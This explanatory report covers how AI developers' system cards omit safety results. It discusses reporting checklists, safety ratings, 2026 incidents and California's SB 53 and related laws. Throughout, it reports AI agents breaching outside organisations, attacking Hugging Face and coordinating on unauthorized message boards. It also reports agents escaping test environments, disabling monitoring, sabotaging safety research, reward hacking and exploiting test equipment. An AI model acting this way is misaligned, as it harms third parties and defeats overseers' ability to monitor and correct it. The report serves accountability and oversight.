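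Developers get no credit for information they published elsewhere. If a benchmark's creators measured how human experts performed, the developer has to repeat the figure in its own report. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place so that they don't miss anything important. The rule is strict, but a reader who has to search four documents for a method may reasonably conclude that the card lacks it.

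Developers can withhold dangerous details without losing points if they give the details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Readers then know that someone with no stake in the release has seen the withheld details.

### What the checklist found in three reports

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria they counted, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, even partly. A developer that matched the best of these reports on each criterion could therefore have met about 70% of the criteria at least partly.

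No report came close to that on any test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. The best result was 11 of 23 for the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

These counts treat partial and full compliance alike. Under STREAM's scoring, a report that at least partly meets 11 of 20 criteria could score anywhere from 5.5 points, if it meets all 11 only partly, to 11 points, if it meets them all fully. The counts are useful for finding gaps, but two reports with the same count may differ a lot in quality.

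All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and each left out something that another included. Google gave confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a score is, but no scores from human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals.

Filling such a gap can produce an unfair comparison. Reed and colleagues added the missing expert scores to Google's results, but the experts' virology scores came from the harder multiple-answer format, while Gemini had taken the single-answer version. That version had also failed to show o3's improvement. The mismatch makes Gemini look somewhat stronger than a fair comparison would.

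Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but printed no example, so readers could not tell whether the score measured the model's recall of facts or its ability to plan a difficult procedure. Anthropic may have withheld examples to avoid helping attackers or to keep the questions out of future training data. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study.

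### How far a checklist can be trusted

The graders had to use judgement even with detailed instructions. For most tests, two of the three authors scored the report independently, then all three discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. Only one person made the first assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because time was short. The graders sent their results to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

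All three graders had helped write STREAM and knew what each criterion was meant to capture, so they probably agreed more often than outsiders would. McCaslin and colleagues had earlier asked five people to score two reports with a draft of STREAM, then clarified its wording. Reed and colleagues still expect reasonable observers to disagree with some of their scores.

A more basic limit is that STREAM measures how fully a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are. Suppose a developer gives its model a biology quiz that any good student could pass, then fully describes the questions, grading and number of runs. The report could earn a high score even though the quiz reveals almost nothing about weapons. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A complete report still helps, because a specialist can see from it that the quiz was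 too easy.

There appears to be no published STREAM assessment of a 2026 card or of any cyber test. McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be fairly simple, and many criteria would carry over unchanged. For example, the page on outside cyber tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview would fall short of the criterion on the number of runs, because the page omits the number of attempts. But STREAM would need additions for cyber ranges, where the result depends on whether the simulated network has defenders and how much computing power the model may use.

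The first criterion, that the developer name the type of attacker, may matter most for comparing cards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers should specify which attacker an evaluation is designed to model. A test of what a novice can do with AI and a test of what a trained team can do may both appear under "biological risk", and a reader who compares their scores will learn very little.

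### Counting gaps by computer

People can apply a checklist to a few reports, but not to thousands of models. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published test results and automatically flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Most of the results come from leaderboards and public databases, so the findings describe AI testing in general more than system cards.

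The system treats each combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule as one entry. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the maximum answer length (missing from 95.6% of entries) and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are (93.9%). Every entry for an agent test lacked both the plan the agent worked under and the limits on its run.

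Developers reported these settings less often than outside evaluators did. Across the 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark for which both had published results, outside evaluators reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers reported none.

Reuel and colleagues also scored each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields and found a median score of 10.7%. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. One of the system's main sources had a matching record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so a benchmark that was described well in a paper could still score badly because the system had no record of it. The list also includes fields that the researchers introduced themselves, such as a link to a plan registered before the test, which nobody had filled in.

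Nearly all pairs of models and benchmarks (98.2%) had results from only one party each, so readers usually had no other score to compare. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported a comparable result.

Some of those differences may be due to chance. If a model had an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs of the same test would differ by more than five points about 44% of the time. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold does not account for this kind of variation. Their system gives no grades, and a flag is best treated as a reason to ask the developer what it did.

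### Comparing a card with other cards

Comparing developers' reports can reveal that one has left out an entire risk, which a checklist for individual tests would miss. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, compared what eight developers had reported about four kinds of danger.

| Risk | Covered by | Not mentioned by |
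|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Deception and misalignment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |

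System cards that cover a risk sometimes give few details about it. In its card for Llama 4, Meta said it had tested whether the model could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but did not disclose the methods or scope. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included detailed biological tests but none for chemical weapons. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for stealth and situational awareness, but described the methods in a separate research paper.

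The comparison shows which companies did not mention a risk, but not why. DeepSeek may have run tests that it did not publish, and it had made fewer public promises than OpenAI or Google.

An older card from the same developer is often a better guide to what is missing, because it shows what the developer was once able and willing to publish. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which happens when a model's training data accidentally includes a test's questions or answers. Contamination can raise a model's score without improving the model.

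Simula found that Anthropic still gave more information about contamination than OpenAI or Google did. Comparing Anthropic only with its rivals would therefore not have shown that it had become less open than before.

The review also contains the clearest example of results reported with little prominence. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. The model was also worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. The card included these results, but the review concluded that Anthropic had reported them "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

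At launch, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. This can be consistent with the institute's finding, because Anthropic was summarising an automated assessment of many behaviours and the institute tested only one. The sevenfold increase is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Still, sabotage of safety research could make every other test less reliable, so readers of the summary needed to know about it. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem industry-wide.

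Some of Simula's criticism is weaker. Simula lists Fable 5's "covert" safeguard among the card's problems, but the card disclosed that safeguard, which Anthropic had hidden only from users.

Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's private test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Outsiders had no access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not release it publicly. They could test Fable 5, but Claude Code recorded switches to an older model only in a separate log. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators had to search those logs to learn which model had answered. For part of June, outsiders could test neither model, because Anthropic had shut both down to comply with a US government order.

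### What ratings measure

A rating condenses many judgements into one grade, so readers need to know whether the graders looked at a company's policies, its reports on particular models, or the models themselves.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

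Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody had yet identified. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' promises and did not check whether the companies had kept them. They describe the scoring as partly subjective, but they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company or reader can challenge any of them.

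A framework score helps explain why some gaps in a card are hard to prove, though it does not identify them. Anyone can check whether a card contains a specific result the company promised to publish, but a company that promised only to consider something "as appropriate" can leave almost anything out without breaking its word. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

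The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is much broader. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, three of which relate most directly to safety documents.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
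| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Eight of the nine companies did worse on risk assessment than on information sharing, and the ninth did equally well on both. This fits the difference between reporting and testing, since a company can publish a lot about its models but assess their dangers poorly. The separate grades also show differences that are not visible in the overall grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received the same grade for risk assessment, but Anthropic's framework received a better grade than OpenAI's or Google's.

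Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, largely from public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also sends companies a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so a low grade may partly reflect missing survey answers. Mistral objected that the method does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. This objection is fair for safeguards that exist only on a developer's own servers, but it doesn't explain a lack of published tests.

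The institute is not a neutral observer. When it released the July grades, its president, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Readers can use the individual grades without sharing that view, but as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out, the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

Independent tests of the models avoid relying on companies' documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026. One set of tests measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best on prompt injection, with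 attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

Such results can expose an omission that no document review would find. If a model cheats on more than half of an outsider's tests and its system card doesn't mention cheating, readers know to ask about it. The tracker has limits, though. A model's rate depends heavily on the scenarios, and Gray Swan developed 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. Gray Swan says it controls its findings and funds its public evaluations independently.

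### Checking cards against the incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, models did things in the real world that their developers had tried to measure in advance, which gave readers another way to check the cards. To compare a card with an incident fairly, a reader has to separate what had happened by the time the card came out from what the developer knew.

*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, covers the attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's July article *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* covers the breaches by Anthropic's models. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, describes some of the later disclosures.

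| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the tests in which Claude models broke into outside organisations |
| Spring | OpenAI's agents take over a German website |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and describes misaligned behaviour in the underlying model as low |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
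| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| 3 September | OpenAI publishes the Astra card |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth breach |

The attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, began two days after GPT-5.6's public release, so OpenAI could not have reported it in a launch card. Readers already knew from the model's High cyber rating that it had strong hacking skills, but they knew much less about how readily it would use them without permission.

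OpenAI measured this directly only after the incident, in the test where GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the test equipment to reach a second flag. It published the result in the card for Astra, eight weeks after GPT-5.6's public release. The earlier gap therefore existed because OpenAI had not yet run the test, not because it had withheld a result.

The attack also involved agents communicating with each other, a danger that tests of a single agent cannot measure. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A model that behaves acceptably alone may behave differently when it can read other agents' plans, so the system card for a model that works in large groups should include group tests.

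Anthropic's case is less clear because the tests in question began in April, before it published the June card. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The disclosure date does not show when Anthropic learned of the breaches. If it learned of them only in July, its June statement reflected what it knew, and the failure was in how it monitored its tests. If it knew earlier, it left out an important result.

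In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from the "very low" it had given Claude Opus 5 in July. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cyber tests. The new rating shows that Anthropic's tests before release had left it too confident, though it does not prove that the old rating was careless. The earlier cards would have been more useful if Anthropic had explained what kind of incident would change its mind.

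In the spring, OpenAI's agents turned the German website into a message board for other agents. OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before the Reuters story of 9 September but kept it quiet, according to The Business Times. That timing suggests they knew when OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September. The same story reports that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorized communication. This pattern is relevant to how well the company can contain its next model, although OpenAI could argue that the German incident did not belong in the Astra card because it involved older models.

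Outsiders can only compare a card with incidents that somebody notices and reports. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. If Hugging Face had missed it, readers of OpenAI's documents might have learned about it much later or not at all. A developer with no known incidents may have safer models or weaker monitoring.

Mandatory reporting would make this kind of check more dependable. OpenAI called for incident-reporting rules in September. In October, the US government's new Super Intelligence Force assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up reporting mechanisms (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By November, OpenAI also had outside evaluators who were "somewhat embedded" in the company, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Evaluators with access to internal test logs and incident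 records could check a draft system card against them and find missing results before the developer publishes the card.

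## How omissions are judged

Whether an omission from a system card is unlawful is a separate question from whether it is misleading. California requires the developers of the largest models to state which languages a new model supports, so a developer that forgets to do so breaks the law without misleading anyone about danger. Another developer may give a badly distorted picture of a model's risks without breaking any rule.

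### Five questions about a gap

To decide how serious a gap is, a reader can ask:

- Did the developer promise the information, or does a law require it?
- Did the developer have the information when it published the document?
- Would the information change a reader's conclusion about the risk?
- Did the developer say that it was leaving something out?
- Is there a good reason for leaving it out?

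An omission is a breach only if the developer had promised to disclose the information or had a legal duty to. Whether it misleads readers depends more on whether the information would have changed their conclusions and whether they knew it was missing. A good reason can excuse withholding details, but it rarely excuses hiding that they were withheld, because a developer can almost always safely disclose that something is missing.

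Judging an omission only by what the developer knew could reward a company for not looking, so a reader should also ask whether reasonable care would have turned up the information. The point matters in California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment. If staff ignored the signs, OpenAI had the information and did nothing with it, but if they missed them, the company's monitoring was at fault.

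### Three gaps compared

Suppose a developer tests a model on 30 questions about biological weapons and publishes one of them with the dangerous steps blacked out. Readers can still see the type of question and the score, and they can tell that something is missing and why. This omission is usually acceptable. It would matter more if the hidden steps were the only evidence of how difficult the test was. In that case, an outside biologist could read the full question and report how hard it is.

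Omitting a test that the safeguards failed is much worse. Suppose ten outside teams attack a model's safeguards. Nine fail, and the tenth finds a jailbreak that works on almost every dangerous request. The developer writes in the card that nine outside teams failed to find a universal jailbreak. This is true, but readers will think the safeguards are stronger than they are. The developer knew about the jailbreak and could have reported that it existed without explaining how it worked.

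If the developer honestly believes that the tenth result is invalid, perhaps because the team attacked an outdated version of the safeguards, it should report the result and explain the problem. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.3-Codex when it disclosed that the model had passed two cyber scenarios by exploiting the test equipment.

A developer that never assessed a risk has no result to hide, but readers may still take its silence as a sign that there is no problem. For example, a developer might release a coding agent without testing whether the agent exceeds its authority. The danger could also be greater than in the jailbreak example, because the developer doesn't know about it either.

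How serious a missing assessment is depends on the model and on what the developer promised. Few people would expect cyberattack tests for a small translation model. A missing loss-of-control assessment is a serious gap for a capable agent whose developer names that risk in its safety framework. The developer could remove the false reassurance by stating that it had not tested for the risk and explaining why, but this would not reduce the risk itself.

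### When withholding is justified

The strongest reason to withhold information is that it would help attackers. A working exploit or a laboratory procedure for a dangerous virus could lead directly to harm. Test scores are usually safer to publish, but if a developer published a table showing that its monitor misses most requests about one type of attack, criminals would know where to concentrate. The developer could instead publish the overall catch rate and state that it had withheld the breakdown.

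Developers also have good reason to keep test questions private, because published ones can contaminate the training data of later models. This justifies withholding most of the questions, but not the number of questions, the grading method or the score. Once a developer retires a test, it can release any questions that are not dangerous in themselves.

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold training methods and private data, but a weaker one for withholding safety results. Competitors can test a released model themselves, so they learn little from its scores in a system card, though they might learn more from the scores of an unreleased model. Readers have reason to be sceptical when a developer cites trade secrets to withhold safety results, because bad results are also commercially sensitive and the developer usually decides alone what counts as a trade secret.

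An independent body can partly solve the problem by reading the withheld material and telling the public whether it supports the card. The STREAM reporting standard gives developers credit for this when they print the reviewer's statement. The statement is most useful if it covers what the reviewer saw, whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer could edit or block the statement. A statement such as "An outside expert had access to the full report" covers only part of this.

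In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how well the evidence supported one conclusion. Such disagreement is evidence that a reviewer is free to criticise.

The main weakness is that reviewers usually see only what the developer gives them. A reviewer who receives nine test reports has no reason to ask about a tenth. Access to internal logs would help, but even investigators with legal powers may struggle to get it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

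### What a transparency report must contain in California

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. The fullest duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

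A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer has to include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise:

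- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

The developer doesn't have to write a separate document. If its system card contains all of this, the card satisfies the requirement.

The law also helps with staged releases by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The report is not yet due while partners have early access only to test the model, but it becomes due once they start using the model in their business.

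Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in SB 53. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
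- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A developer could therefore leave some important dangers out of its card without violating this part of the law. The list does not include political manipulation. It also appears not to include help for a human hacker who closely directs the model's work, although this is one of the main threats in developers' own frameworks.

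SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer does not have to include details that a specialist would want, such as an example question, the number of runs or a description of its prompts. The o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports lacked full details of elicitation, and the same gap in a new card would not by itself violate the law.

### Redactions, promises and misleading statements

SB 53 lets a developer redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the type of information it removed and justify the redaction, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Blacking out a weapons question with a short explanation fits these rules well, but deleting a test result without disclosing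 the deletion fails the requirement to describe what was removed.

Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer may therefore have told the state privately about a risk that seems to be missing from its system card.

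SB 53 also makes a developer's promises enforceable. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. The legislature did not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards they should trigger. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

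The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune reported in February 2026, depends on this duty. The text is also relevant to the risk tiers missing from the Astra card. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, that tier appears to be the result of an assessment under its framework, and OpenAI would have to summarise it. If OpenAI assigned no tier, the question is whether its framework committed it to assigning one.

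Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Silence alone is probably not a "statement", so a developer that never mentions a risk may not violate this ban. But a selective account could violate it. In the jailbreak example, the sentence about the nine teams could be misleading because of what the developer left out. If the tests were part of a catastrophic-risk assessment, a large developer would probably also have failed to summarise the results properly.

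A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to qualify, so the money alone is a weak deterrent. The penalty clause omits smaller frontier developers, even though they also have to publish reports and avoid misleading statements.

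Outsiders would struggle to discover most unreported tests, but employees may know about them. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation of the law to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

### How California could check the reports

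*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Policymakers know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules with confidence, but waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

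SB 53 is much more detailed about disclosure than about checking. It does not require anyone to audit system cards routinely or to compare a redacted report with the full version. Ziosi and co-authors recommend that California strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also identify choices the state still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be.

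Several contributors have since taken jobs at organizations with a stake in the answers. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser works at OpenAI. Readers should take this into account, though it doesn't discredit the recommendations and may reflect how few people know the subject well.

### The EU, New York and Illinois

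The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for more explanation than SB 53 does. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a model report in which they justify accepting the model's risks and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Critics of system cards have often asked for this. The public may see much less, because signatories agree to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

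The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the Act since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large company could be fined far more than in California.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and co-authors. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). Illinois adds an audit duty, which could address the main weakness of SB 53. An auditor with access to test records could notice that a developer had run ten tests and reported only nine.

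### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information about the Hugging Face incident and its response (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta sued on 16 November.

The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

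Most of Bonta's allegations concern how OpenAI tested its models. He says the company removed safeguards during training and experiments, used a flawed test environment and failed to supervise its agents. But he also alleges that OpenAI misled people by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes.

The alleged deception therefore concerns OpenAI's public assurances as well as its conduct. In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, however, Bonta does not name a system card or accuse OpenAI of leaving a result out of one. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its "own internal policies", which may or may not include the published framework that SB 53 makes binding.

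The case could still affect system cards, because developers make similar assurances in them. If a court finds a general promise of strong monitoring deceptive, developers will have a reason to replace such promises with specific claims. A specific claim, such as OpenAI's admission in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, would be much harder to attack as misleading.

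SB 53 may also fit the Hugging Face attack poorly. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. An attack without such harm counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

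A later discovery may come closer to meeting the definition of a critical safety incident. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether this met the definition would depend on how the agents did it and how much danger it revealed.

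Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta also seeks court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. He seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe $400,000 in total. The court could count violations differently. The orders and the claim on profits may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

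### The undisclosed incidents

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The larger figure comes from OpenAI's account to investigators, and IBTimes UK notes that it is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

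If the numbers are right, OpenAI had information the public lacked about more than 50 incidents. On 16 September, it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. After that, OpenAI could not easily justify omitting an incident just because it seemed minor.

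It is less clear how much the missing incidents would change a reader's conclusion. If the agents briefly reached the internet and did nothing there, the incidents would add little to the 27 already public. One undisclosed attack on an important system could matter more than all the others combined. OpenAI may also have needed time to investigate or warn the organisations involved. Bonta's office says it does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

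OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by listing each incident's date, what the agent reached and whether it affected anyone outside the company. If a vulnerability was still open, OpenAI could leave out the target's name and state that it had done so.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the Hugging Face attack, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

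Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests, so Pusateri is right that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. The reports OpenAI published in August count against the claim that it hid the attack. But disclosures after July don't make an earlier assurance accurate. To prove deception, the state will have to identify particular statements and show that they were misleading about how OpenAI was testing its models at the time.

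### Whether legal risk makes developers say less

One objection to laws like SB 53 is that they punish developers for making clear promises. California can penalise a large developer for violating its own framework, but sets no minimum standard for how strict the framework must be. A promise to delay release if a model reaches a certain test score is much easier to enforce than a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

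OpenAI's loosely worded commitment to use risk tiers and Anthropic's tiers without binding safeguards are both consistent with this objection, but neither proves that legal risk caused the vagueness. SaferAI already gave low scores to all twelve frameworks it assessed in 2025, the year California passed the law.

Lawsuits could also discourage developers from publishing unwelcome findings. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report about agents that disabled monitoring. Four advocacy groups have separately sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), goes further by quoting company leaders' warnings about AI and Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A cautious lawyer could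 conclude from both cases that a company should admit less.

The objection is more convincing for promises than for test results. Under SB 53, a large developer can write a vaguer framework, but it still has to summarise the results of assessments done under it. The law also lets the developer redact sensitive details and protects reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that weakens its framework has to publish and justify the change, so critics can at least see it.

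Candour can also reduce legal risk. Bonta's deception claim mainly concerns reassuring statements, and a developer that describes the weaknesses in its monitoring is harder to accuse of misleading people. The advocacy groups' suit is more worrying for candid developers, because the groups cite the companies' warnings as evidence that the technology is too dangerous to keep developing. But a company that stopped warning the public while its own tests showed serious danger would risk making misleading statements.

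Legislators could reduce the advantage of vague promises by requiring every framework to specify details such as which result would trigger a safeguard and who decides whether a model has reached it. They should avoid naming particular tests, because a test can become too easy for models within months, as CVE-Bench did.
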